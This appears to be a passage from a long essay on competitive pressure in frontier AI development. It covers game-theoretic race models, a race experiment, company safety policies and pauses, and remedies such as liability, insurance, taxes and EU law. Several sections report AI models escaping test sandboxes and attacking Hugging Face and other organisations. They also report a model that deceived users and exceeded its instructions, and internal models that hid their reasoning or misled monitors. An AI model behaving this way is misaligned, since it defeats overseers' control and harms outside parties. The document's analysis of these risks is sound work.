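Safety also depends on when a company releases a system it has already built. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this decision with two firms and two periods. A firm can release its product in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, and withdraw it in the second if it isn't. It can instead spend the first period testing. Testing may fail to detect a danger, but it never produces a false alarm. Because AI companies build on similar methods, if one firm's product is dangerous, the other's is more likely to be dangerous too.

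A firm that releases a safe product alone has a first-mover advantage and keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this in AI. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, and a company with a better model can use it to develop the next one. Customers also find it hard to replace an AI agent that has learned their habits. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit from users' data may be weak where rivals can get similar data or where additional data soon stops helping.

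The size of this advantage can change the kind of game the firms are playing. Suppose the market is worth $1 billion in each period, and there is a 55 per cent chance that the product proves dangerous, in which case the firms in the market would together owe $1 billion in liability. The two firms' products are so similar that either both are safe or both are dangerous, and testing always reveals which. The tables show each firm's expected profit in millions of dollars, with firm A's first. In this table, a first mover keeps 90 per cent of the market.

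| | Firm B tests first | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests first** | 225, 225 | 45, 305 |
| **Firm A releases now** | 305, 45 | 175, 175 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that a first mover keeps only 70 per cent.

| | Firm B tests first | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests first** | 225, 225 | 135, 215 |
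| **Firm A releases now** | 215, 135 | 175, 175 |

The firms are now in the trust game, and each will test if it expects the other to. In the bad outcome, both release now. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out, and find that this kind of race greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms may release too early. If the first mover's share were 60 per cent, testing would be each firm's best choice regardless of what its rival did.

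In this model, firms are more likely to race when their technologies are similar. A firm with a safe product then knows that its rival's will be safe too, so it expects competition later and has more reason to secure customers early. If the risks in the first table were independent instead of identical, the 90 per cent advantage would produce the trust game rather than the prisoner's dilemma.

Competition can also make firms wait too long to release a technology. If their products are alike and tests are imperfect, each firm wants the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Suppose the chance of danger is 60 per cent, tests catch four dangerous products in five, and the first firm to release keeps 55 per cent of the market. A firm that released alone would expect to earn $20 million, while its rival would expect to earn $180 million by waiting. Both firms therefore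 wait, and each expects to earn $92 million. Together they expect $184 million, which is less than the $200 million they would have expected if at least one had released immediately.

Choi and colleagues sort the outcomes into three regimes by how likely the technology is to be dangerous, assuming that liability equals the profit from a safe product and that all periods count equally. If a firm's product is less likely than not to be dangerous, the firm expects an immediate profit, so the firms would release early even if they decided together. Somewhat above 50 per cent, competition can cause a race to the bottom. As the danger rises further, firms release early too seldom, and above about 73 per cent nobody releases early with or without competition. A stronger first-mover advantage extends the race into higher levels of danger, up to about 67 per cent.

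"Too little" means too little for the firms' joint profit. If a dangerous product would do enormous harm to other people, society prefers both firms to wait, unless it cares far more about the second period than the first. Waiting may then benefit the public even though it lowers the firms' joint profit. Properly set liability can align the firms' joint interest with the public's, but each firm may still want to release before the other.

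### People in a simulated race

These results describe what calculating players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paid them to play a technology race game in pairs, with each player running a company. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

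The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the points. Unsafe choices also earned slightly more in each round, but a winner who had made them risked a setback that wiped out all the points earned in the race. The risk for a winner who had always chosen unsafely was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game, and it was half that for one who had done so half the time.

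The experimenters had preregistered a prediction that players would choose unsafe development less often in the 90 per cent version than in the 60 per cent version. From the second round onwards, players chose it 56 per cent of the time in both, compared with 64 per cent in the 10 per cent version, which the experimenters added later. A player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe choices either.

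The rules help to explain why so many people took the risk even in the 90 per cent version. As in the 2013 model, a tiny lead was enough to win the whole prize. Against a rival who always played safe, a player could gain that lead with one unsafe choice in nine rounds, which carried only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. A player who did this could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from playing safe throughout and sharing the prize.

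Players responded to each other more clearly than to the size of the risk. In the main analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development roughly doubled if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern, which resembles a race to the bottom, only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

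The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just made a safe choice, the one who was behind seemed more likely to make an unsafe choice next, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead tended to be more reckless. Every participant also faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would have taken without one. Setbacks hurt only the player who had them, so the experiment also leaves out the harm to others that makes AI races worrying.

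In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models played the same race and adopted more extreme and less varied policies than people had. This may matter if companies use AI systems for strategic advice, but a model's choices in a short game are poor evidence of what a board of directors would do.

### Assumptions that change the answer

In the illustration with five firms, the winner takes everything. If each loser received half as much as the winner whenever there was no disaster, the firms would reduce their effort on speed from 0.29 to 0.17. The same thing happens if speed matters less to the result, for example if a firm's chance of winning depends on the square root of its speed. Both changes bring the race closer to an ordinary market, where the second-best supplier also makes money. Racing is therefore much more worrying if AGI gives its first owner a lasting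 lead than if several companies reach it within months of each other and share the customers.

In the illustration, the prize is also equally valuable whenever it arrives, so the firms lose nothing by going slowly. If AGI would cure diseases, delay would prolong illness, and the best speed for society would be above zero. A model that omits this harm exaggerates how much of the racing is wasteful.

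Most of these models assume that safety slows a firm down. Better safety techniques make this trade-off less severe, but firms may respond by going faster. In the illustration, if a new technique halved the chance of disaster at any given speed, five firms would double their effort on speed, from 0.29 to 0.57, and the chance of disaster would not change. This complete cancellation is specific to the illustration, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms could possibly go. Safety work that customers will pay for, by contrast, makes a firm more competitive. Choi and colleagues leave out spending on safety and say that the next step is to include it.

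The results also depend on what developers can learn. Armstrong's teams choose once and find out afterwards whether they have caused a disaster. The firms in Choi's model can test, watch each other and withdraw a dangerous product, which is why they sometimes hold back. But releasing a product is useless as an experiment for a firm that cannot withdraw it. The finding of too little early release therefore applies to faults that companies can correct, such as unreliable advice or a security hole, and gives little reassurance about a system that escapes human control.

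### Who the racers are

None of these models requires the racers to be capitalists. The racers only have to want to be first, or to lose something if a rival is first. Armstrong and colleagues write about "teams" and suggest building trust between nations as one way to reduce enmity. Emery and colleagues call their players firms or states, and mention the American fear of a German bomb as a reason for haste in the Manhattan Project. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, models a race between the United States and China. The models of Bueno de Mesquita and Choi include profit, but the same equations would apply to a ministry that valued prestige or security in the same way.

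Capitalism can still affect the models' inputs, since private investment has probably brought more companies into the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the motives for speed into the contest for the prize, the danger that all developers share, and discounting, or valuing early returns above later ones. Investors who want quick returns would strengthen discounting, which would make even a monopolist hurry.

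Governments may feel more enmity toward their rivals in a race than companies do. A company that loses can often copy the winner or buy its product, while a government may see a rival's victory as a threat to its existence. In the 2013 model, when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so two governments that each considered the other's success as bad as a disaster would run the same risk as four companies with half as much enmity.

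## How AI companies have acted under competitive pressure

The conduct of frontier AI companies in 2025 and 2026 provides a different kind of test from economic models, which show what racers would do under chosen assumptions. If Marx's coercive laws of competition applied strictly, no company could hold back alone, and all of them would take much the same risks. If the pressure is real but weaker, some companies should hold back some of the time, watch their rivals while doing so, and ask for rules that bind everyone.

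### Promises that depend on rivals

At first, companies copied each other's safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train more dangerous models until it had suitable safeguards. Anthropic was the first laboratory to make such a commitment, according to a TIME profile of Dario Amodei, and OpenAI and DeepMind followed. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have made their promises depend more on what rivals do.

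The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on the grounds that OpenAI's own safeguards would then do less to protect the world. To do this, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce that it is lowering its requirements, judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more careful than the rival. OpenAI said the last condition was meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

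Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception in a footnote. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay development only if it believes it is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and security standards that no company could reach by itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", but he denied that the company had made a U-turn.

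These revisions are the clearest evidence of competitive pressure, because the companies gave their rivals' conduct as a reason. They don't show that the pressure comes from the pursuit of profit, since a developer that cared only about preventing a catastrophe might revise its promises for the same reason. Anthropic's new condition also has a weakness, because if two companies make this kind of promise and each sincerely believes the other is ahead, neither has to delay.

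The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, which may be part of the explanation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and said the release was experimental.

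### Staying at the frontier

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026), which Nick Couldry cites against OpenAI, gives a more complicated account of competitive pressure than Couldry suggests. Pachocki explains that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because he considers this "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". But he stresses that he does not think researchers as a group should greatly accelerate this research. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist.

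Pachocki is describing a collective action problem that OpenAI itself faces, but staying at the frontier is a different aim from making money. He says OpenAI sought far more computing power from about 2017 because it wanted to influence the effects of AGI and thought it could not do so without being at the frontier. He also thinks the best argument for building smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. A laboratory with no shareholders could reason the same way.

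The Decoder reported that OpenAI expected AI systems to be doing a significant part of its research by March 2028, and that it also wanted an international body able to slow AI development.

Some staff at these companies think the danger is extreme. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports his warning that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. At least some people in the race are therefore not acting out of ignorance of the risk. These remarks do not show whether those people continue because rivals would build the technology anyway, because they expect to build it more safely, or because they think the benefits justify the risk.

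### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, during an internal test of hacking ability. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts more than 17,000 separate actions over one weekend. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

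The pause did not stop other research or new releases. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, according to company figures that Fortune (2026) published in September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and the Sol and Luna models later that month, a pace that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls "breakneck speed". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's critical level for hacking, and that releasing it would require stronger safeguards.

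Later in September, agents escaped again and OpenAI paused training a second time. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. Not For Private Gain has asked how quickly OpenAI resumed work on the same models after only partial repairs. One would expect a second escape if OpenAI had hurried, but it might have missed the weakness even if it had taken more time.

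On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, though it described a rigorous version of this as an aspiration. In October OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

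The cancellation is evidence against the view that competition strictly compels companies, because OpenAI gave up a finished product in the middle of a race. But it probably cost OpenAI less than it seems, since the company had launched three other models that month and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and business customers would soon have noticed. The decision therefore fits the argument that markets reward safety about as well as it fits the idea that OpenAI sacrificed profit for the public.

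### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is harder to explain as quality control, because the model did not yet exist. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November until at least January, and said no incident had prompted this. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in general releases, which would cost the company revenue sooner than a delay in training.

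Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay. A newly listed share can jump for many reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it counts somewhat against the view that they always demand speed. Couldry doubted that a company would hold back just before a stock market flotation. The announcement doesn't resolve that doubt, because Amodei made it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had already raised $81 billion.

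Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If each generation takes 13 weeks to develop and work cannot begin without the previous model, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 15 weeks, or by about 15 per cent. It would slow development less if researchers could use an older model in the meantime. The non-profit METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even a 15 per cent delay would offset only a small part of that increase.

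### Models that stay inside the company

The waiting period addresses a danger that remains even if a company cancels a release, because recursive self-improvement can use models that customers never see. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some employees wanted to restrict frontier models to internal use, and others wanted companies to stop training new ones.

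A company that kept a model for internal use would give up some sales but wouldn't necessarily slow the race. An unreleased model can still bring its owner prestige, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It can also help to build its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases. Its November guidance, *Managing frontier AI risk*, includes alignment tests and close monitoring for models used inside the company.

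Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Their doubts deserve weight because they know more than outsiders about their managers and the models. But they were predicting a choice that executives had not yet made, and because Mills did not name them, outsiders can't tell how typical they are.

### How much the companies differ

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers, staff and investors, but each has held back a model, at different stages of development. OpenAI cancelled a model weeks before its planned release because, as Ray reported, it fell short of the company's safety standard. Anthropic postponed a model before starting to train it, and ABC News reported that no specific incident had led to the decision. Competition evidently leaves these companies some freedom over when to slow down.

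However, the comparison is a limited test of Marx. In his example, a firm has to copy its rivals only when their method is cheaper, and an honest model may be more profitable than a deceptive one. Safeguards against biological weapons would be a harder test, because customers gain little from them. A company can also act differently while facing the same rivals. Gangwar reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month. Its decisions probably depended on how each model behaved in tests as well as on how cautious the company was.

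Competitive pressure may also take time to change how companies behave. Marx's kind employer could keep the old method for as long as his savings lasted, and investors have given AI companies enormous sums. If that money runs short, careful and careless companies may start to act more alike.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, but accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

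The mechanism is plausible because skilled staff are scarce and can judge a laboratory's safety work better than most customers. Strong insurers paid for a second, stricter credit rating for a similar reason. But Amodei's only evidence is his own experience of recruitment. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter.

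Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. Amodei admits that although a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and if he is right, they don't justify the faster race. But a faster race with better practices might still be safer than a slower one without them if Amodei is right that careful development can make the risks very small.

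### Asking for rules while racing

Several of these companies have asked governments to restrain them. In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, went further, arguing that governments should regulate frontier models somewhat as they regulate aircraft. Models above a computing power threshold would need independent tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that might speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

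The same month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that recursive self-improvement might arrive before institutions were ready. Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause, but only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. In Sen's assurance problem, each party likewise cooperates only if it is assured that the others will.

In September Amodei divided his proposals by who would have to act. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators access like that of employees, but limits on the pace of development would require coordination across the industry and then between countries. So at that stage the company was acting alone only on the measure that would slow it least. The November delay was a greater sacrifice. According to Trent, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the September essay within hours, but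 endorsing it didn't require them to give anything up.

OpenAI has made similar requests. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they can make an "extremely strong" case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for collective action by laboratories and government measures that "shift incentives", which implies that present incentives are inadequate. Yet in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. They want to limit how far AI outstrips people while companies continue to compete.

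Critics suspect Anthropic of a commercial motive. When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Trent makes both accusations, calling talk of the frontier a moat. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while it asked everyone to slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the company's talk of a pause was sincere. He told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead".

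Some of Anthropic's positions are hard to explain as attempts to protect its business. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and he says that obeying safety rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only a comfortable, predictable market would probably take the opposite position on both. Amodei also argued for regulation before the Senate in July 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. But he wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, and he asked for the strictest rules only after his company had become a leader. He says new evidence of danger changed his mind. The danger and the company's lead grew at the same time, so the timing fits both his explanation and self-interest.

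A company can also have both safety and commercial motives for the same decision. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the model's reasoning from users. Pachocki writes that the main purpose was to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable, so that researchers could keep using it to detect bad behaviour. A secondary purpose was to stop others from copying the model by training on its output. The Staffordshire potters may have had similarly mixed motives for their 1863 petition. A rule that benefits its sponsor can still be good, but a legislature should check whether it would burden the sponsor's rivals.

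### Evidence that could settle the question

A few kinds of evidence would help to separate a company's sincerity from its self-interest. Lobbying records could show whether it pushes privately for the clauses it supports in public. Its response to a bill that would burden it more than its rivals would be more informative than another essay. Its conduct when it falls behind would also be more informative. If Anthropic extends its delay in January because its safety work is unfinished, even though a competitor has overtaken it, that will be better evidence of sincerity than a delay it began from a strong position.

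Establishing what competition causes is harder still, because the companies' record is short. Bennett and colleagues could compare thousands of garages with different numbers of rivals nearby, but there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and they all compete with one another. Investment, political attention and the models' abilities also rose together in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's two pauses each followed an escape, so fear of another accident or of new laws would explain them just as well as a change in competition. Public statements aren't enough to separate these causes, because companies choose what to publish and when.

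Testing records would be more useful. If companies disclosed how long they tested each model and which faults they knew about at release, researchers could compare this information with the dates on which rivals announced new models. If testing became shorter after a rival's announcement, even for models with similar abilities, and returned to normal when no launch was near, competition would be the most likely cause, whatever reasons the companies gave.

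## Whether law and agreements can remove the pressure

In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, James Miller argues that markets are probably leading humanity towards an uncontrollable superintelligence. Miller, who has a doctorate in economics from Chicago and wrote a free-market textbook, also credits markets with making most people in rich countries wealthier than medieval kings. He explains the danger through a series of externalities, each harder to correct than the last.

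He begins with a noisy bakery. It disturbs only a few neighbours, so they can bargain with the baker, who might offer them money or free bread. Anyone who still minds the noise can move away. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, the baker can't negotiate with every resident, but the city's government can limit the smoke and measure whether the air improves. If the pollution spreads around the world, one government's limits are not enough, and countries have to agree.

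Agreement is harder when the harm is delayed. A homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years has a reason to repair it even if he plans to sell this year, because buyers will pay more for a sound house. Politicians get no such reward for preventing damage that will appear after they leave office. Agreement is also harder when people disagree about whether the pollution does any harm, and politicians may not understand it well enough to judge. Miller puts AI's threat to human survival in this last group.

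Miller's examples are more informative about the victims than about the polluters. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so an AI regulator has far fewer parties to watch. Miller also thinks employees who expect AI to kill everyone can justify staying, since their company would replace them with people almost as good at the job. A reader replied that this excuse doesn't work for a chief executive, who decides what the company spends its money on.

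### Liability

A court can make a company pay for harm after the event. Choi and colleagues, who modelled when AI firms release their products, also worked out how much a firm should have to pay. The harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does, should equal the benefit to consumers divided by the firm's profit:

(*D* − *L*)/*L* = *C*/*B*

Here *D* is the total harm, *L* the firm's liability, *C* the consumers' benefit and *B* the profit. Suppose a safe product earns the firm 10 and benefits consumers by 30, while a dangerous one causes 100 of harm. The right liability is 25, because (100 − 25)/25 equals 30/10.

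The firm is charged 25 rather than the full 100 because it receives only a quarter of the benefit, and would be too cautious if it bore all of the harm. Society gains from an immediate release if the chance of danger is below 40/140, or 29 per cent. A firm liable for 25 releases below 10/35, which is also 29 per cent. If it were liable for 100, it would release only below 9 per cent, and if it were liable for 10, it would release up to 50 per cent. The rule maximises the total gain but leaves the victims 75 short, so a government that wanted to compensate them fully would have to find the rest elsewhere.

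The rule stops working when the right liability is more than the firm owns. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 100, the firm should be liable for 2,500. But if it owns only 200, it will release the product whenever the chance of danger is below 4.8 per cent, although waiting would be better for society unless the chance was below 0.4 per cent. Raising the firm's legal liability further would not change its decision, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

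In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes penalizing companies for catastrophic risks while they can still pay. When a company causes a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk it took. If an accident cost $10 million but had one chance in a thousand of costing $1 trillion, the company would pay about $1 billion extra. Adam Smith likewise thought a man who threw a stone over a wall should be punished even if he hit nobody. The proposal depends on small accidents happening before large ones and on courts estimating the odds sensibly.

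Even the right liability rules don't end the race to release first. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest weakening two of its causes, the first-mover advantage and the similarity of AI systems. Public support for models that anyone can download would reduce the first-mover advantage, and more computing power for universities would encourage different approaches. But nobody can recall a downloadable model once thousands of people have copied it. Choi and colleagues concede that governments may have few ways to influence either cause, and that direct regulation may then be justified.

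### Compulsory insurance

If a company can't pay for a catastrophe, the law could require it to buy insurance from someone who can. The company in the earlier example is worth $100 billion, and its product has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. An insurer covering all the damage would have to charge at least $10 billion. If the insurer waived the charge once the company had spent $3 billion to remove the risk, the company would spend the $3 billion. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the company had done so, it would charge the same either way, and the company would keep the $3 billion. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take less care.

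The outcome therefore depends on the insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws on cases where insurers made their customers safer and cases where they didn't. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research. He finds that insurers add little where customers and courts already punish carelessness, as they do with most faulty products. Insurers can do more about catastrophes that hurt outsiders, especially when firms could not pay the damages, face strong competition or have overconfident founders.

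For insurance to reduce the pressure, insurers have to inspect each company, base its premium on its own risk, make it bear part of any loss, and refuse to cover it if it is reckless. But insurers also compete, and some have undercharged for risk to win customers or rewarded companies for completing checklists. A badly designed insurance law could move the race to the bottom from AI developers to their insurers.

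Trout proposes a single specialised insurer that would cover a few large developers for catastrophes only. Ideally the developers would own it together, which would give each of them a financial reason to watch the others. He would ban a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because it would be insuring itself.

American nuclear power works partly on this principle. Each plant has $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at roughly $190 billion, so even this arrangement would leave the public to pay for most of such a disaster. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $700 billion of capital in 2024, less than the $1 trillion in the example. Major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI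 from corporate policies, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026).

### Taxes

A tax could charge companies for the danger they create, just as the tax in the layoff model charges them for the sales their rivals lose. Governments can estimate lost wages from payroll records, but they have no comparable record for disasters that haven't happened, so a tax on catastrophic risk depends on someone's judgment of how likely those disasters are. Guerreiro and colleagues show why this reliance on judgment matters when developers are more optimistic than everyone else and regulators can't tell how optimistic they are.

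Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a model, and a disaster would do $100 billion of damage to other people. The government makes the developer pay for the damage if a disaster happens. The model has a 20 per cent chance of causing one, but the developer believes the chance is 2 per cent. It therefore expects to pay $2 billion and releases the model, whose expected damage is $20 billion. The penalty would have to exceed $500 billion to stop the release.

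Developer B knows its model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The expected damage is $5 billion, so on these figures the release is worthwhile. But with a $500 billion penalty, B would expect to pay $25 billion and would not release the model. The government needs a different penalty for each developer, so it has to know how risky each believes its model is. If it asks, both will claim to be worried, because worried developers get the lower penalty.

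The government could instead charge a fee in advance, based on its own estimate of the damage. This would stop A, but Guerreiro and colleagues find that the fee still doesn't produce the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects tests to persuade the government to share its optimism, so it misjudges what a test is worth.

They recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows a release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. If it requires a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the model widely. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. More than 50 financial regulators already run trials of this kind, and Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 was a voluntary example.

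But a small trial may miss the danger. In their model, the chance that a trial reveals the risk grows more slowly than the number of users. If it grows with the square root, a trial with 1 per cent of the users needed for certainty has only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the risk. Their model also assumes that harm to outsiders is proportional to the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. That assumption is reasonable for a product that spreads false information, but it doesn't fit the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before they had any customers.

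A tax can also be useful without being set at exactly the right level. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests using tax revenue to pay for better regulators, which wouldn't require anyone to put a price on the risk.

### Licensing and testing

The European Union has gone furthest towards direct control. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, though no developer of general-purpose models has to wait for a licence. Because these duties apply to every such company that sells in Europe, a careful developer loses less to a careless one, just as the party-wall law Smith cited stopped builders from undercutting each other.

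Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. They would concern the attack on Hugging Face and attacks on three organisations by Anthropic's Claude, which had got onto the internet during testing. The Commission said only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

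The case may expose a gap in the law. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act requires them to. If it doesn't, Europe can regulate the models that companies sell but not the unreleased ones that most worry many of the companies' employees.

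The fines may also be too small. A company with sales of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion, which might be less than it gains by reaching the market first. The Commission's power to order a model off the European market is a stronger threat.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating a stronger bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block a dangerous model unless a federal court overruled it, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models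 and had published no text. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### Agreements between companies

If governments don't act, companies could agree among themselves to slow down. Miller suggests permitting this, which would put to good use the kind of conspiracy against the public that Smith warned about. A cartel raises prices and slows innovation, and he thinks slower innovation might be worth the higher prices. He admits that the companies could become too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world.

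American antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements between AI companies. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these automatically, such as price-fixing, and judge others by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways AI companies could cooperate, including testing each other's models, sharing accident reports, and pausing together if a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause carries the most legal risk because cartels usually agree to produce less.

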